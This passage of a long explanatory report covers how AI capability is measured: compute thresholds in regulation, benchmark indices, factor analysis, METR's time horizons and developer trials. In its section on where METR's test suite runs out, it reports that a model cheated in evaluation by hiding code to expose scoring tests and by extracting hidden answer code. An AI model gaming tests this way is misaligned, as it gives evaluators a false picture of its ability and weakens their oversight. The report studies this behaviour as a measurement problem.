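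Transformer also argues that if regulators abandoned thresholds and relied on direct tests of dangerous capabilities, every developer would have to run expensive evaluations on every new model, including thousands that obviously pose no such risk. Start-ups would suffer most. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, are available only after release, when it may be too late.

This is a good defence against the complaint that large models are often harmless, because a false alarm then leads only to a round of tests. It is a weaker defence against Hooker's point about obsolescence, because efficiency gains, distillation and inference all increase the number of capable models that the filter misses. Defenders of thresholds have partly accepted this. Transformer suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or extending the law to any model with capabilities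 similar to those above the line. Arnold and Bernardo say that a law that isn't updated may soon fail to cover what lawmakers intended. They note that the final version of SB 1047 allowed its thresholds to be updated only for inflation.

### How many models will cross the thresholds

A filter is useful only if it lets most models through. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will exceed each training-compute threshold. They projected the world's total compute use for AI, which grows about 4.1× a year in their median case. They assigned 40% of it to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

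| | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated count, April 2025 | about 30 | 2 |
| Forecast for the end of 2028 (median) | 165 | 81 |
| 90% interval | 103–306 | 45–148 |

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. This is roughly compatible with Kumar and Manning's forecast, but the two are not independent, because Kumar and Manning fitted their model to Epoch's data.

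Such forecasts are hard to check because so many developers keep their compute figures secret. Any later count therefore relies partly on new estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that compute for the largest training runs has grown about 5× a year and that the largest have probably passed 10²⁶, which fits the forecasts. But training compute for GPT-5 and other leading models grew more slowly because developers had turned to reasoning training, a shift that trends from 2017 to 2023 could not reflect. If the slowdown lasted, fewer models would cross 10²⁶ than the forecasts imply. Epoch expected it to be temporary and thought that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

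The counts are not a forecast of how many models the law will cover. The EU's rules don't apply to a model available only in China, for example, and may not apply to video generators. But they might apply to a company that modifies someone else's model.

Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. It would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so the regulator's workload would stay about the same. But if the largest runs keep growing 5× a year, a model that matches today's largest run would fall below the threshold in about 17 months, however dangerous it was.

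Whether to raise or lower a threshold therefore depends on what it is meant to catch. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models. As those improve, a fixed threshold catches more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced, which is a reason to raise it. Lawmakers worried about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice build a weapon, have a reason to lower the threshold, because efficiency gains let smaller and smaller training runs produce that ability.

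### Misses and false alarms

Both kinds of error have already occurred, if we take the EU's definition literally and use Epoch's index as a rough measure of capability. The table compares each model with the best score when it was released. The compute figures come from published details of the models, except for GPT-4.5, whose exact compute is unknown.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Index score | Best score at the time |
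|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 129.0 | 130.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | about 3 × 10²⁴ | No | 139.7 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | probably over 10²⁶ | Yes | 137.6 | 142.7 |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | about 3 × 10²⁴ | No | 140.6 | 147.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest miss in the table, because it was closer to the frontier than GPT-4.5 was a month later, yet only GPT-4.5 crossed the compute threshold. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was seven points behind the best model, so whether it counts as a miss depends on how close to the frontier a model has to be. The threshold correctly flagged Llama 3.1-405B when it came out, but by the end of 2025 the model was 26 points behind and had become a false alarm.

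A compute threshold can eliminate most of the work of testing, but the dangerous models it misses are hard to find by other means. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 20 of them cross the threshold, and 5 have some dangerous ability, including 4 of the 20. A regulator who tests only the 20 tests 2% of the models and finds four of the five dangerous ones. Random checks on 50 of the other 980 models would have only about a 5% chance of including the fifth.

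Adding benchmark scores as a second filter would help more, and they are easy to apply. Models like R1 stand out on ordinary benchmarks within days of release, and the EU's Act already allows regulators to classify a model by its capabilities, using benchmarks among other evidence. A regulator could use compute to decide which models a developer must examine before release, and benchmark scores to identify strong models that used little compute. Both filters could miss ESM3, since it took a tenth of the threshold compute and general benchmarks don't test protein design. The Commission would have to rely on experts to notice a specialised model of that kind, and then use its power to designate it individually.

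## Combined benchmark scores as a measure of general capability

AI models are difficult to compare because they are rarely tested on the same set of benchmarks. Developers choose which results to publish, and testers stop using old benchmarks once most new models score near 100%. Averaging the available scores would favour models tested on easy benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together. It put DeepSeek-R1 slightly above GPT-4.5.

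### How the index compares models that took different tests

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Anson Ho and colleagues placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They adapted a formula from educational testing:

expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

- *C* is the model's capability.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%.
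- α is the benchmark's slope. A steep benchmark separates models of similar capability sharply, while a shallow one spreads its scores over a wide range of models.

Suppose that models A and B have only one benchmark in common:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 50% | not tested | 69% |
| Model B | not tested | 88% | 50% | 69% |

The averages are equal, but B did much better on Medium, the benchmark both models took. To put both models on one scale, we can set the difficulty of Medium to 0 and assume that every slope is 1. A's 50% on Medium then gives it a capability of 0, and B's 88% gives it a capability of 2, because σ(2) = 0.88. From the other scores, we get a difficulty of −2 for Easy and 2 for Hard. For the missing scores, the formula predicts that B would get 98% on Easy and A would get 12% on Hard.

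Two models are not enough to estimate the slopes. If the slope of Hard were 2 instead of 1, A's predicted score on it would be 2%. Epoch has scores for many more models, so it can look for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit those scores.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, nor does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later changed the scale so that GPT-5 scores 150.

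### Factor analysis and the search for one general ability

Giving each model a single capability number makes sense only if the benchmarks mostly measure the same thing. Researchers check this with *factor analysis*, which starts from the correlations between benchmarks. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, a single hidden quantity, called a *factor*, may explain all the scores. Each benchmark has a *loading*, which in the simplest case is its correlation with the factor.

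If one factor explained everything that two tests share, their correlation would be the product of their loadings on that factor. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would correlate at 0.72. If two coding tests with those loadings correlated at 0.85 instead, they would share something beyond that factor, and an analyst might add a second factor for coding.

Factor analysis doesn't identify what a factor represents. Anything that raises all the scores together, including a model's size or release date, can produce a strong first factor.

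Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between pairs of parts was 0.64. Kearns fitted five factors, one of which accounted for 72% of the variation that the parts shared. Differences in parameter count explained 47% of the variation between models on that factor.

When Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, the average correlation fell only to 0.48. The strongest single dimension captured about 62% of the variation in scores before this adjustment and about 49% after it. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size, which seems too strong because most of the correlation remained. Parameter count also doesn't measure how much text a model learned from, so some of the remaining correlation may reflect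 better training.

Kearns proposed a different statistical model, in which an AI model's size influences several abilities. Instead of one dominant factor, it gave two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a smaller one, which accounted for 14%. But a version that ignored size and only put the scores on a logit scale gave almost the same split, so the dominant factor may be due more to the scale used for the scores than to size. Kearns's model predicted held-out puzzles with a lower average error than observational scaling laws did (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

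### Release date and economic benchmarks

Developers of the newest models often keep their size secret, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release date instead. The data came from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as of 6 July 2026, and covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each being one model at one reasoning-effort setting. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

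The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and release date explained about half of the differences between models' scores on that factor. After Zhu removed the part of each benchmark score that release date could predict, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just under the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with an interval ranging from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7 points.

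Newer models tend to be better, so the factor's correlation with release date partly reflects real differences in capability. But the part of the factor that tracks release date doesn't help someone choose between two models released in the same month.

Four of the twelve benchmarks are meant to represent paid work or multi-step tasks with software tools. One of them is GDPval, a set of tasks from various occupations. Zhu used two tests to check whether these economic benchmarks measure an ability that the academic ones miss, and the results differed.

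In one test, Zhu used parallel analysis to check whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. This method keeps a factor only if it is stronger than the factors that usually appear in random data. Only the general factor passed. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks grouped together on one of them, but none of the usual criteria justified using three.

In the other test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but larger than chance would easily produce.

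### How the structural and predictive tests can disagree

The structural test was very hard for a second factor to pass. Once the twelve benchmarks are put on the same scale, each contributes one unit of variation, for a total of 12. The first factor accounted for 9.53 units, which left 2.47 for everything else. With 96 configurations, parallel analysis would keep a second factor only if it accounted for more than 1.57 units, or nearly two-thirds of the remainder. The second factor accounted for 0.91 units, which was below that threshold.

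A pattern can be useful even if it is too weak to pass that test. If two models have the same average score but one is consistently better at using tools, knowing this helps predict its score on another tool-use benchmark. The predictive test can detect this benefit even if the difference in tool use accounts for only a small part of the variation across all twelve benchmarks.

But the predictive result doesn't show that economic benchmarks are special. Three factors improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks by slightly more. Zhu also left the other economic benchmarks in the data when predicting each one, so those benchmarks may have supplied some of the information. The advantage reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, though those methods were less accurate overall.

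The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. Zhu cites one study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60. A single number captures most of the differences between models on these benchmarks, but a company that needs a model for a particular job should still look at the tests closest to that job.

### What the component benchmarks measure

Combining benchmarks reduces the effect of one badly designed test, but it doesn't remove errors that many tests share. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and, as Zhu reports, found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. Only 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. A benchmark without evidence of construct validity may still measure the ability it is named for, but users have to assume that it does.

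In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" describe different abilities. They analysed 48 of the benchmarks, excluding four that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems. If the abilities are different, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not.

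The general factor may also explain this correlation. If strong models do better on everything, tests of knowledge and reasoning will correlate even if they measure different skills. Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability before comparing the benchmarks, and they suggest doing so in future work.

The format of a test also affected the rankings. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, two benchmarks' sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as their testing the same concept. The rankings divided most clearly between tests that an AI model judges and all the others. Refusal tests often use an AI judge, so the effects of format and concept are hard to separate completely. Still, an index made mostly of multiple-choice tests could partly measure skill at answering multiple-choice questions, and adding more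 such tests would not correct this.

Some individual benchmarks seem to measure something other than what their labels say. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that ranking models by BBQ accuracy gave results closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so an improvement may just show that a new model reasons better.

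### Commonsense benchmarks and outside tasks

Correlations between benchmarks cannot show whether the scores predict performance on other tasks. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested this for four popular common-sense benchmarks. They ran 23 models with publicly available weights on these benchmarks and on eight outside tasks, including working out what a character falsely believes and deciding whether a story is physically possible.

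The benchmarks predicted performance well on only a few of the tasks. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task. But on tasks such as understanding indirect requests, no positive correlation was clearly distinguishable from chance. Benchmarks also did no better at predicting tasks from their own domain, such as social reasoning, than at predicting others. On average, a model's rank differed by six places out of 23 between a benchmark and an outside task.

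Gevers and Daelemans found no statistically significant correlation after adjusting for model size, model family and results on three benchmarks that don't test common sense. With so many adjustments and only 23 models, the study could have missed a real relationship. When they predicted results for model families left out of the data, adding commonsense scores raised the share of variation explained on the physical-story task from about 4% to 45%, so those scores did contain some useful information.

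Gevers and Daelemans also tried revised versions of the benchmarks, with bad questions removed or sentences reworded, but these were no better at predicting the outside tasks. The reworded WinoGrande was much worse at predicting the false-belief task, with a correlation of 0.35.

The outside tasks are short tests, some of them very short. One has 31 questions, so a score of about 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Noise of that size would weaken any correlation. The study is good evidence against choosing a model by its commonsense score, but it is weaker evidence about an index that combines dozens of benchmarks.

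### When anchor benchmarks behave differently over time

An index that covers several years needs benchmarks that both older and newer models have taken. In the example of models A and B, Medium was this link, or *anchor*. Suppose B had seen some of Medium's answers during training and would have scored 73% instead of 88% without them. Using the 73% score would lower B's capability from 2 to 1 and halve its lead over A.

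Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looked for this problem in a scale built from 4,605 scores of 782 models, with ten anchor benchmarks and a formula much like Epoch's. Zhu planned to compare models released before and after each anchor's publication, but seven of the anchors were older than nearly all the models.

Zhu therefore tested whether models of equal estimated capability scored differently on an anchor depending on their release year. Six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test this way showed such differences. Training on the test questions could have caused this, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

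Leaving out the six anchors barely changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions of the scale. But it changed the distances between models, which affected Zhu's estimate of how quickly AI was getting cheaper. The table shows the estimated annual fall in price per token for a given level of capability, from January 2025 to July 2026.

| How the estimate treats uncertainty about capability | All ten anchors | Without the six |
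|---|---|---|
| Uses random draws from each model's range of plausible values | 40% | 29% |
| Moves uncertain values towards those of models from the same period | 53% | 30% |
| Ignores the uncertainty | 59% | 32% |

The method Zhu planned in advance used random draws, and with that method the difference between the two columns could be due to chance. With the other two methods, the difference was too large for chance to be a likely explanation. Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings is not evidence of agreement on the size of the gaps.

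The anchors belong to Zhu's scale, so these results don't show how much Epoch's index would change. The two scales have a correlation of 0.93 across 504 models, but the gaps between models' scores could still differ from one scale to the other.

### Why ranking is easier than measuring progress

A student who gets 80% on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 40%, but not necessarily twice as good. Claims about AI capability have the same limitation. An index score estimates how well a model does on benchmarks in general, and benchmark performance is a proxy for what people want the model to do. A ranking can still hold when both relationships are imprecise, as long as higher values on one side of each relationship usually go with higher values on the other.

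To claim that one model is twice as capable as another, we would need a scale with a true zero and equal units. To claim that progress is accelerating, we would need at least equal units, so that a gain of 10 points represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale. For either claim, the combined score would have to track general capability almost exactly.

Benchmark scores alone cannot establish equal units. Suppose we replace each capability *C* with a "strength" *K* = e^*C*, and each difficulty *D* with *M* = e^*D*. The formula for the expected score becomes

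σ(α(*C* − *D*)) = *K*^α / (*K*^α + *M*^α).

If *C* rises from 0 to 1, 2 and 3 over three years, *K* rises from 1 to 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so progress looks steady when measured by *C* but accelerating when measured by *K*. Both scales predict the same benchmark scores, so no benchmark result could show which is the right one for capability.

Changing the benchmarks in an index can also distort its trend. Epoch reports that the best score on its index began to rise faster in 2024. Developers introduced reasoning models around then, and many new benchmarks tested maths, coding and multi-step problems, which those models do best. Adding these benchmarks could have favoured those models and exaggerated the acceleration.

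The estimated slopes should account for new benchmarks that separate models more sharply. But the formula assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from its slope and difficulty. If the newer benchmarks follow a different curve, a change in the tests may appear in the fit as a change in the pace of progress.

### Using an index to follow trends

One reply is that the logistic scale is a reasonable convention. If a model's capability rises by 1, its odds of a right answer on a benchmark with a slope of 1 rise by a factor of 2.7. A steady trend therefore describes a definite change in benchmark performance, even if it doesn't measure intelligence or usefulness. Replacing the logistic curve with a similar one would also change small gaps more than the broad trend. This is a fair defence of the index as a summary of test results, but it doesn't help if the set of benchmarks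 has changed.

Epoch treats a change in the index's slope as a change in the pace of AI progress. It found a similar acceleration in a group of maths benchmarks and in the length of tasks that models can complete, which makes the acceleration less likely to be a quirk of one index. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the measures were independent, because they may all reflect a shift towards harder reasoning tasks. A better check would be to recalculate the trend with different sets of benchmarks and different curves, and see whether the acceleration remains.

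Some questions about trends can be answered from the ranking of models alone. Suppose an open model released in July matches the best closed model from January. The open model is six months behind on any scale that ranks the models in the same order, however many points separate it from the best closed model in July. If that lag used to be a year, open models are catching up. Rankings can't show whether the best models are improving faster, though, because the advance made in six months could be large or small.

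## Coding tests and task length as measures of useful work

A ten-point gain on a combined benchmark index has no obvious meaning outside the index. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to do a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

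How much a model adds to a company's output takes months to observe and depends on the people using it. The time horizon and other coding tests give results faster. Because the time horizon is expressed in hours, it sounds like a measure of useful work, and many people treat it as one. Researchers have begun to check these tests against what happens when real developers use AI.

### From human times to a time horizon

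*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the time a task takes people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours, METR counts the task as two hours long, because the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 is 2. Where METR lacks reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from quality checks.

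METR then runs each model six times on each task and scores the attempts automatically. Finally, it fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*)).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with ln *h* as the model's capability and ln *t* as the task's difficulty. But Epoch infers difficulty from the models' scores, while METR measures it by timing people.

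The formula also means that the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^β. Suppose a model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. Making the tasks 16 times longer divides the odds by 16, so β is 1 and the odds are *h*/*t*. Since the odds are 4 when *t* is half an hour, the horizon *h* is two hours. The curve predicts that this model will complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

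A user who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time could rely on it only for half-hour tasks, a quarter of the headline figure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which reported METR's first results, found that the 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time across tasks that take people two hours. The model itself usually finishes much faster, and its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that learned which tasks the model consistently completes could use it more reliably than the 50% suggests.

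### Where the test suite runs out

METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes in 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and now warns that its existing task suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

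Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and harder ones it can't. If a model solves most of the hardest tasks, METR can't tell from the data at what task length its success rate would fall to 50%. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR had to guess how long these would take people more often than for shorter ones.

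Small changes in the results can greatly change an estimate extrapolated beyond the longest task. Suppose a model completes 80% of 8-hour tasks and 67% of 16-hour tasks. A curve through those two points reaches 50% at 32 hours, twice the length of the longest task. If the model instead completes 75% of the 16-hour tasks, the curve is flatter and reaches 50% at about 226 hours. METR fits its curve to many more tasks, but it also has to extrapolate beyond the longest of them.

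The problem was worse when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in a trial submission to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software.

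| How METR treats attempts with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each way of handling cheating has a different fault. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes credits the model for finding the answer key, which doesn't fix a customer's software. For measuring useful work, 11.3 hours is the most sensible of the three estimates, but METR doesn't consider any of them robust.

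METR still concluded that the model was not significantly better than the best competing models at software and research tasks. Because its own proxy had failed, METR had to base this conclusion on other proxies, namely the long-term trend and benchmark scores provided by OpenAI, the company under evaluation.

In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

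### Errors in the human times

Every time horizon depends on how long people took to complete the tasks. METR counts only their successful attempts, so a task that most people fail may look shorter than it should. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons with these errors in mind. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

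The doubling time is more robust because an error that changes every task's human time by the same proportion cancels out. If all the human times were half what they should be, every horizon would be half its true length, but the ratios between horizons would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with task length. This could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

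Even if the time horizon doubles steadily, progress may not be steady. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty for AI systems barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose almost evenly outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Treating them as equal overstates progress in the years when models' horizons moved through the 2-to-30-minute range.

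### Costa's audit of the public record

Predicting a future model's time horizon from its planned training compute requires data on both for many existing models. In the independent preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined records up to 12 August 2026 for 62 selected AI systems and found only seven with both a compute estimate and a METR horizon.

Another 36 had only a compute estimate, including all 35 with publicly available weights. The remaining 19, all closed models, had only a horizon. They included every closed model in the sample released in 2026. A line fitted to the seven models with both measures would therefore provide little information about the newest models.

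The gap is partly due to Costa's use of METR's newer measurements. METR had also measured open models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking on its older suite. Adding those results would help, but only if they can be put on the same scale as the newer ones.

METR introduced the newer suite in January 2026. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models and found that the new values generally fell within the old error bars. Costa compared seven models that had horizons from both suites. He found a slope of 1.206, with an interval from 1.021 to 1.390, for the new horizons against the old on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite had changed every horizon by the same percentage.

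With that slope, if one model's horizon is twice another's on the old scale, it is 2^1.206, or about 2.3, times as long on the new one. A trend that doubled every 7 months on the old scale would double every 5.8 months on the new one, even though the models are the same. Forecasters who plot old and new values together could mistake part of this change for faster progress.

Seven models are too few to say how large the distortion is, and the true slope could be barely above 1. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 models. The simplest remedy is to use only models measured on the same suite, which METR's re-estimates allow for recent years.

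Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record came from METR's newer suite. These 52 results share tasks, scoring methods and statistical choices, so they don't count as 52 independent confirmations of the trend.

### Task length in real research work

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and allow automatic scoring. In its original study, METR rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as having to coordinate in real time or use a limited resource carefully. They averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Models did worse on the messier tasks than their length alone would predict, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones.

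For comparison, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents inside the company completed research tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% for tasks needing four to eight. Success also depended on the kind of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

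In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that METR's chart greatly overstates what models can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He focuses on tasks that agents complete 80% of the time.

OpenAI's figures give some support to that argument, but the trend depends on the success rate. We can fit METR's curve to them by treating the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

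| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's chart, but the 80% horizon hardly moved. Both estimates are rough, especially the 80% one, which is extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those used to fit the curve. They suggest that agents could have become much better at attempting long tasks without becoming reliable enough to leave unsupervised.

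Part of the gap in absolute length comes from how METR measures task length. It times people who are new to the code, so a task it lists as two hours may take someone who works on the project much less time. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took much longer than the regular maintainers. The models' success rates roughly matched the predictions of METR's curve based on the contractors' times, but were lower than those based on the maintainers' times. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to a day's work by a new freelancer than by an experienced employee.

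### A randomised trial with experienced developers

Joel Becker and colleagues at METR tested the value of AI to experienced developers more directly in 2025. They recruited 16 people who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of about five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best coding models at the time.

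In the trial, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted large time savings.

The developers' impression of their own speed was also a proxy. A company that surveyed them would have concluded that the tools saved a fifth of their time, when the tools had slowed them down. This is a good reason to distrust self-reported time savings, even from experienced people who have just finished the work.

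The result doesn't contradict the time horizon as METR defines it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about 50 minutes was based on tasks it did alone, and the people it was compared with were new to the code. The developers in the trial knew their projects well, and their tasks took about two hours on average. They also had to write prompts, wait for the model and check its work. The AI might have helped more on an unfamiliar project. The trial shows that a horizon of nearly an hour doesn't mean a model will save an expert nearly an hour.

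AI models have improved a lot since then, so METR began a larger trial in August 2025. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect on speed.

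METR considered these results weak evidence and thought they probably understated the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI on half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how much time they spent on each task.

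Holding back tasks from a trial can hide a benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the others. The average saving is 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, only one of the remaining six benefits, and even a perfectly randomised trial finds a saving of just 8%. Randomisation makes the comparison fair only for the tasks included in the trial.

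This problem gets harder to solve as AI improves, because fewer developers will agree to work without it. METR said it would change the study's design. Paying more might bring some developers back, and assigning whole teams or periods of time to work with or without AI would give individuals less choice. But either approach would cost more and take longer.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

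Most coding benchmarks count a solution as correct if it passes automatic tests. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also want readable code that follows the project's conventions, includes its own tests and won't cause trouble later.

In 2025, METR compared automatic tests with maintainers' standards on 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of its attempts, but none of the passing solutions METR reviewed was ready to be accepted. Common faults included too few tests, poor documentation and untidy code. Many of the solutions would still have saved some work, because fixing them would usually take less time than starting again.

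In March 2026 METR published a larger check using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) lists poor code quality and broken conventions among the reasons.

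METR adjusted that figure for the maintainers' own inconsistency. The maintainers also reviewed human-written solutions that their projects had already accepted, without knowing who had written them, and approved only 68%. METR would therefore count a 34% approval rate for AI solutions as half the human rate. Without this adjustment, a reader might blame AI for rejections that human developers would have faced too.

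The check gave the models only one attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a rejected solution after reading the maintainer's comments. Some of the rejected solutions might have needed only small changes. The results are therefore better evidence that a solution can pass tests without being finished than that the models couldn't have finished it.

A program can also pass all its tests and still have faults that a reviewer might not notice, such as weaknesses that let an attacker in. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a study in which nearly 40% of the programs written by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, had security weaknesses. The researchers tested an early version of Copilot and chose situations in which such weaknesses were likely, so the percentage is weak evidence about current models.

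### Faults in the tests themselves

A benchmark may also fail to measure whether a model solved the stated problem. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which developers had been using to compare coding models. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function name that the problem never mentioned.

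That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly might still score only about 84%. The real limit may be a little lower, because OpenAI didn't audit the problems that models usually passed.

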